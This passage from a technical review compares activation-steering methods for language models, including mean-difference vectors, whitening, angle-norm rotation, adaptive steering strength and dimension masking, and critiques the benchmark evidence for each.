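Most of the AxBench gain comes from the projection. Applying it to the plain mean difference added 0.28 to 0.36 points, compared with 0.36 to 0.47 for the full method. The rest comes from switching to the grand mean, which is probably a better reference than a single set of neutral texts because those texts may differ in style from all the concept texts. Jorgensen and colleagues found a different benefit, the removal of a shared offset, which the plain difference already cancels.

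Xenos and colleagues also deliberately created a by-product. For ten concepts, they took about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. The grand-mean vector without projection then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score 0.543, not far below the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction.

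This is good evidence for removing variation that other concepts share, but weaker evidence about outlier dimensions, since a topic direction can spread over thousands of coordinates. The main comparison doesn't include a whitened vector or one with its outlier dimensions deleted, so it can't show whether a simpler fix would have worked as well.

### Comparing vectors

Researchers often use the cosine between two steering vectors to judge whether a model represents two concepts as related. The offset common to all activations cancels if each vector is a proper difference, but a shared baseline can still raise the cosine. Suppose $v_1 = \mu_1-\mu_0$ and $v_2 = \mu_2-\mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is the mean of the same neutral set. If the three means lie at equal distances from a common centre, in directions at right angles to each other, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5 even though the concepts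 are unrelated. A few noisy high-variance dimensions in $\mu_0$ are enough to produce this similarity.

Whitening might make such comparisons more meaningful. One theory holds that the natural way to compare concept vectors uses the covariance of the unembedding, the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every next token. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this across languages in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. They rotated a concept vector from one language into the activation space of another and measured its cosine with the vector computed directly in the second language. They did this with and without whitening for 17 models and four language pairs.

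Whitening did not help. It gave a higher cosine than plain rotation 50.3% of the time, with an average gain of 0.0009. As a control, Acharya and colleagues whitened with fake covariance matrices that had the true variances but random directions, and these gave a higher cosine 51.0% of the time.

However, the whitening may have been too weak to show a benefit. Acharya and colleagues added 0.1 to every variance before whitening. If most of the true variances are much smaller than that, the whitening barely changed the vectors, which would also explain the tiny gain. The experiment also did not test whitening with the covariance of activations, which are where outlier dimensions occur.

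While analysing the failure, they found that concept vectors tend to have small components along the unembedding's high-variance directions. They ordered the directions from highest to lowest variance, went down the list until the directions accounted for half of a vector's squared length, and recorded the share of total variance those directions covered. The average share was 93% for concept vectors and 76% for random ones. In three of the 17 models, though, the share for concept vectors was no higher than for random ones.

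They then steered five models with separate parts of each concept vector. The top part lay in the 10% of directions with the highest variance, and the bottom part in the 10% with the lowest. The table shows how much each part raised perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Strength | Top part | Bottom part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | +4.6% | +2.9% |
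| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | +383% | +223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | +11% | +13% |

In Mistral-7B, the bottom part of the steering vector did more damage than the top part, but both ruined the text. Acharya and colleagues propose removing the top part before using the vector. The evidence for this is weak, because it would help in at most three of five models and they chose which steering strengths to highlight after seeing the results. Less damage is also an advantage only if the remaining vector steers equally well.

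### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. If $s$ is the steering direction with length one and $r$ is the activation's length, they write the steered activation as

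$$y = \beta\, r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; u\right)$$

where $u$ is the direction of the part of the original activation at right angles to $s$. The number $\gamma$ is the cosine between the steered activation and $s$, so it sets the angle, and $\beta$ sets the length.

The first step was to train linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given activations scaled to unit length did about as well as those given the raw activations. Classifiers given only the length performed close to chance, so the information about these concepts is in the direction of the activations.

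This result seems to favour rotating activations over adding vectors to them. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates each activation within a fixed two-dimensional plane, which preserves the activation's length. An adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point partly along the feature direction, so it does not affect unrelated text.

In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, keeping the activations' length fixed made text worse at high steering strength. They compared a rotation, which preserves length, with an addition that reached the same angle for each token. At $\gamma=0.7$, the rotation raised perplexity much more and lowered MMLU scores more. When they lengthened the rotated activations by 20%, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the target concepts changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

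Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for other information. The formula allows a more specific explanation. With $\gamma=0.7$ and $\beta=1$, the part of the activation perpendicular to $s$ shrinks to 71% of its original size. Plain addition leaves that part unchanged and makes the whole activation longer, by about 40% if it was originally perpendicular to $s$. Lengthening by 20% therefore goes about halfway back to plain addition. They tried no larger increase, so the best value could be higher.

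One of their results doesn't fit neatly with this. When they added the same vector to every token and then restored the original lengths, the model behaved much as it did without the restoration. Length seems to matter only when the method forces every token to the same angle. This could be because a fixed addition barely turns the longest activations, while an exact target angle turns them as far as the rest, but nobody has tested this explanation.

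The mean offset affects rotations in another way, because they measure angles from the origin. For the activations with a constant 30 and a steering direction at right angles to them, reaching $\gamma=0.7$ by addition requires a vector of length 33, compared with 15.5 without the constant. The same target angle therefore requires a much larger change, relative to the text's content, in a model with a large offset. Measuring angles from the mean activation would avoid this, but Aparin and Gaintseva's six methods all use the origin.

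Xenos and colleagues take a simpler approach, scaling the steering vector to a fixed fraction of the length of each token's activation. This makes a strength setting easier to transfer between layers and models. Within one layer, it changes little for most tokens because their activations have similar lengths.

#### Plain addition against more elaborate methods

Dalili and colleagues compared several steering methods on TruthfulQA. They scored each method by multiplying the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't do well by giving noncommittal answers. The methods included MiMiC, an affine map that matches the means and covariances of two sets of activations, and Spherical Steering, which rotates activations. Their own method, COBRAS, computes a new direction for each activation from nearby examples and keeps the activation's length fixed.

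| Model | No steering | Plain mean difference | MiMiC | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 69.7 |

The plain mean difference beats MiMiC in all four models, so using the covariance did not help here. It also beats the rotation in three, though the gap in Falcon-7B is well within the noise. COBRAS is better still, by 2 to 7 points, but it adapts to each activation, so its advantage is not evidence that fixed length itself helps.

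The plain mean difference can have worse side effects. When Dalili and colleagues used it to make Falcon-7B less toxic, it reduced toxicity more than any other method but raised perplexity from 15 to 76, while COBRAS left perplexity at 15. The direction of the plain mean difference may be good enough even where steering every input with the same strength is not.

### Strength that depends on the input

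In-Distribution Steering chooses a strength for each token by asking how far it can push before the activation stops looking natural. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect activations from prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour and reduce them to their top principal components. They then use the largest strength that keeps the steered activation inside that group:

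$$\max\ \alpha \quad\text{such that}\quad d_M\big(P(h+\alpha v)\big) \le \epsilon$$

$P$ is the projection onto the top components, $d_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the group's mean, and $\epsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the group lies. If no steering strength brings the activation within $\epsilon$, the method uses the strength that brings it closest. The vector $v$ is a plain difference of means, so whitening affects only the steering strength.

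Vogels and colleagues compared this with steering at two fixed strengths and with MERA, which raises an activation's projection on $v$ to a set threshold without using covariance. The table averages their results over six models on two open-ended tasks, one on hallucination and one on preferring immediate rewards. A gain of 1 would mean steering produced the target behaviour in every answer that had lacked it.

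| Method | Gain, hallucination | Perplexity | Gain, immediate reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 3.7 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.52 | 3.9 |

The two adaptive methods performed about equally well, and both did far better than a fixed strength. The advantage therefore seems to come from adapting the strength, with or without Mahalanobis distance. Even that is uncertain, because the fixed strengths were weak. In Gemma-2-2B, the average strength over layers and tokens on these two tasks was 0.21 to 0.33 for the adaptive methods and 0.08 for a fixed strength of 1. A fair comparison would also tune the fixed strength.

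Keeping steered activations close to natural ones didn't always preserve accuracy. On MMLU, where the aim was to turn wrong answers into right ones, In-Distribution Steering cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about half.

The projection onto principal components could also work badly in a lopsided layer. Vogels and colleagues keep enough components to explain 40% of the variance, and in tests on Gemma-2-2B, keeping between 30% and 42% worked best. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring distances in many dimensions. But in the invented example where one dimension holds 62% of the variance, the projection would keep only that dimension. The method would then set the steering strength using a dimension that might be unrelated to the behaviour, and would ignore how unusual the activation had become in the other dimensions. Standardising first would avoid this in the example.

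Typicality can also be used to decide whether to steer. Dalili and colleagues built a gate that weakens steering on prompts whose activations are far from the examples used to build the vector. They fitted four steering methods, including the plain mean difference, on TruthfulQA and applied the gate to Llama-3.1-8B. The gate restored accuracy on school mathematics problems and MMLU nearly to the unsteered model's level, but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 to 4.5 points. For a plain mean difference, gating looks more useful than changing the vector's direction, at least when the model also has to handle unrelated requests.

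### Steering only some dimensions

Roh and colleagues take the opposite approach to deleting outlier dimensions and steer only the largest ones. They keep the steering vector's values in the top dimensions of their size ranking for each subject and set the rest to zero:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(m\odot v)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors dimension by dimension. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, $v$ was the mean activation on questions that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly minus the mean on questions it got wrong.

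Steering only the selected dimensions raised accuracy by an average of 3.09 points, compared with 1.51 points for steering all dimensions. Steering only the selected dimensions did better in 34 subjects and worse in 5, with 18 ties. In clinical knowledge, for example, it raised accuracy by 12 points, compared with 6 for steering all dimensions.

Like the largest losses in the removal experiments, these gains are probably overestimated, because Roh and colleagues report each method's best result over all the settings they tried. They tested only 50 questions per subject, and the average gain is about one and a half questions. The restricted version also had more settings to pick from, because it varied the number of dimensions. A fair test would choose the settings on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. The steering experiments also lack a comparison with randomly chosen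 dimensions, so some of the benefit could come from steering fewer dimensions, whichever they are.

The steering vectors may also be unreliable. Each is computed from 50 questions, split by whether the model answered correctly, and the noise in such a small sample is greatest in high-variance dimensions, which are often among the largest. Roh and colleagues also average over all tokens in a prompt, including the start-of-text token, where dimension 334, one of the largest, has a value of about 2,000. If questions the model gets wrong average 120 tokens and those it gets right average 100, that token alone adds about 3.3 to the vector in dimension 334. The mask would keep this difference, even though it comes only from prompt length.

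*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) selects dimensions by how well they distinguish examples with the target behaviour from examples without it, which is closer to what steering needs than selecting by size. It then multiplies each selected value by a factor instead of adding a constant, so that the change adapts to the input. However, this makes the size of the change depend on the dimension's offset again. With the same factor, a dimension at 30 moves 60 times as far as one at 0.5, even if both carry the same amount of information about the behaviour. Scaling each value's deviation from its mean would adapt to the input without that bias.
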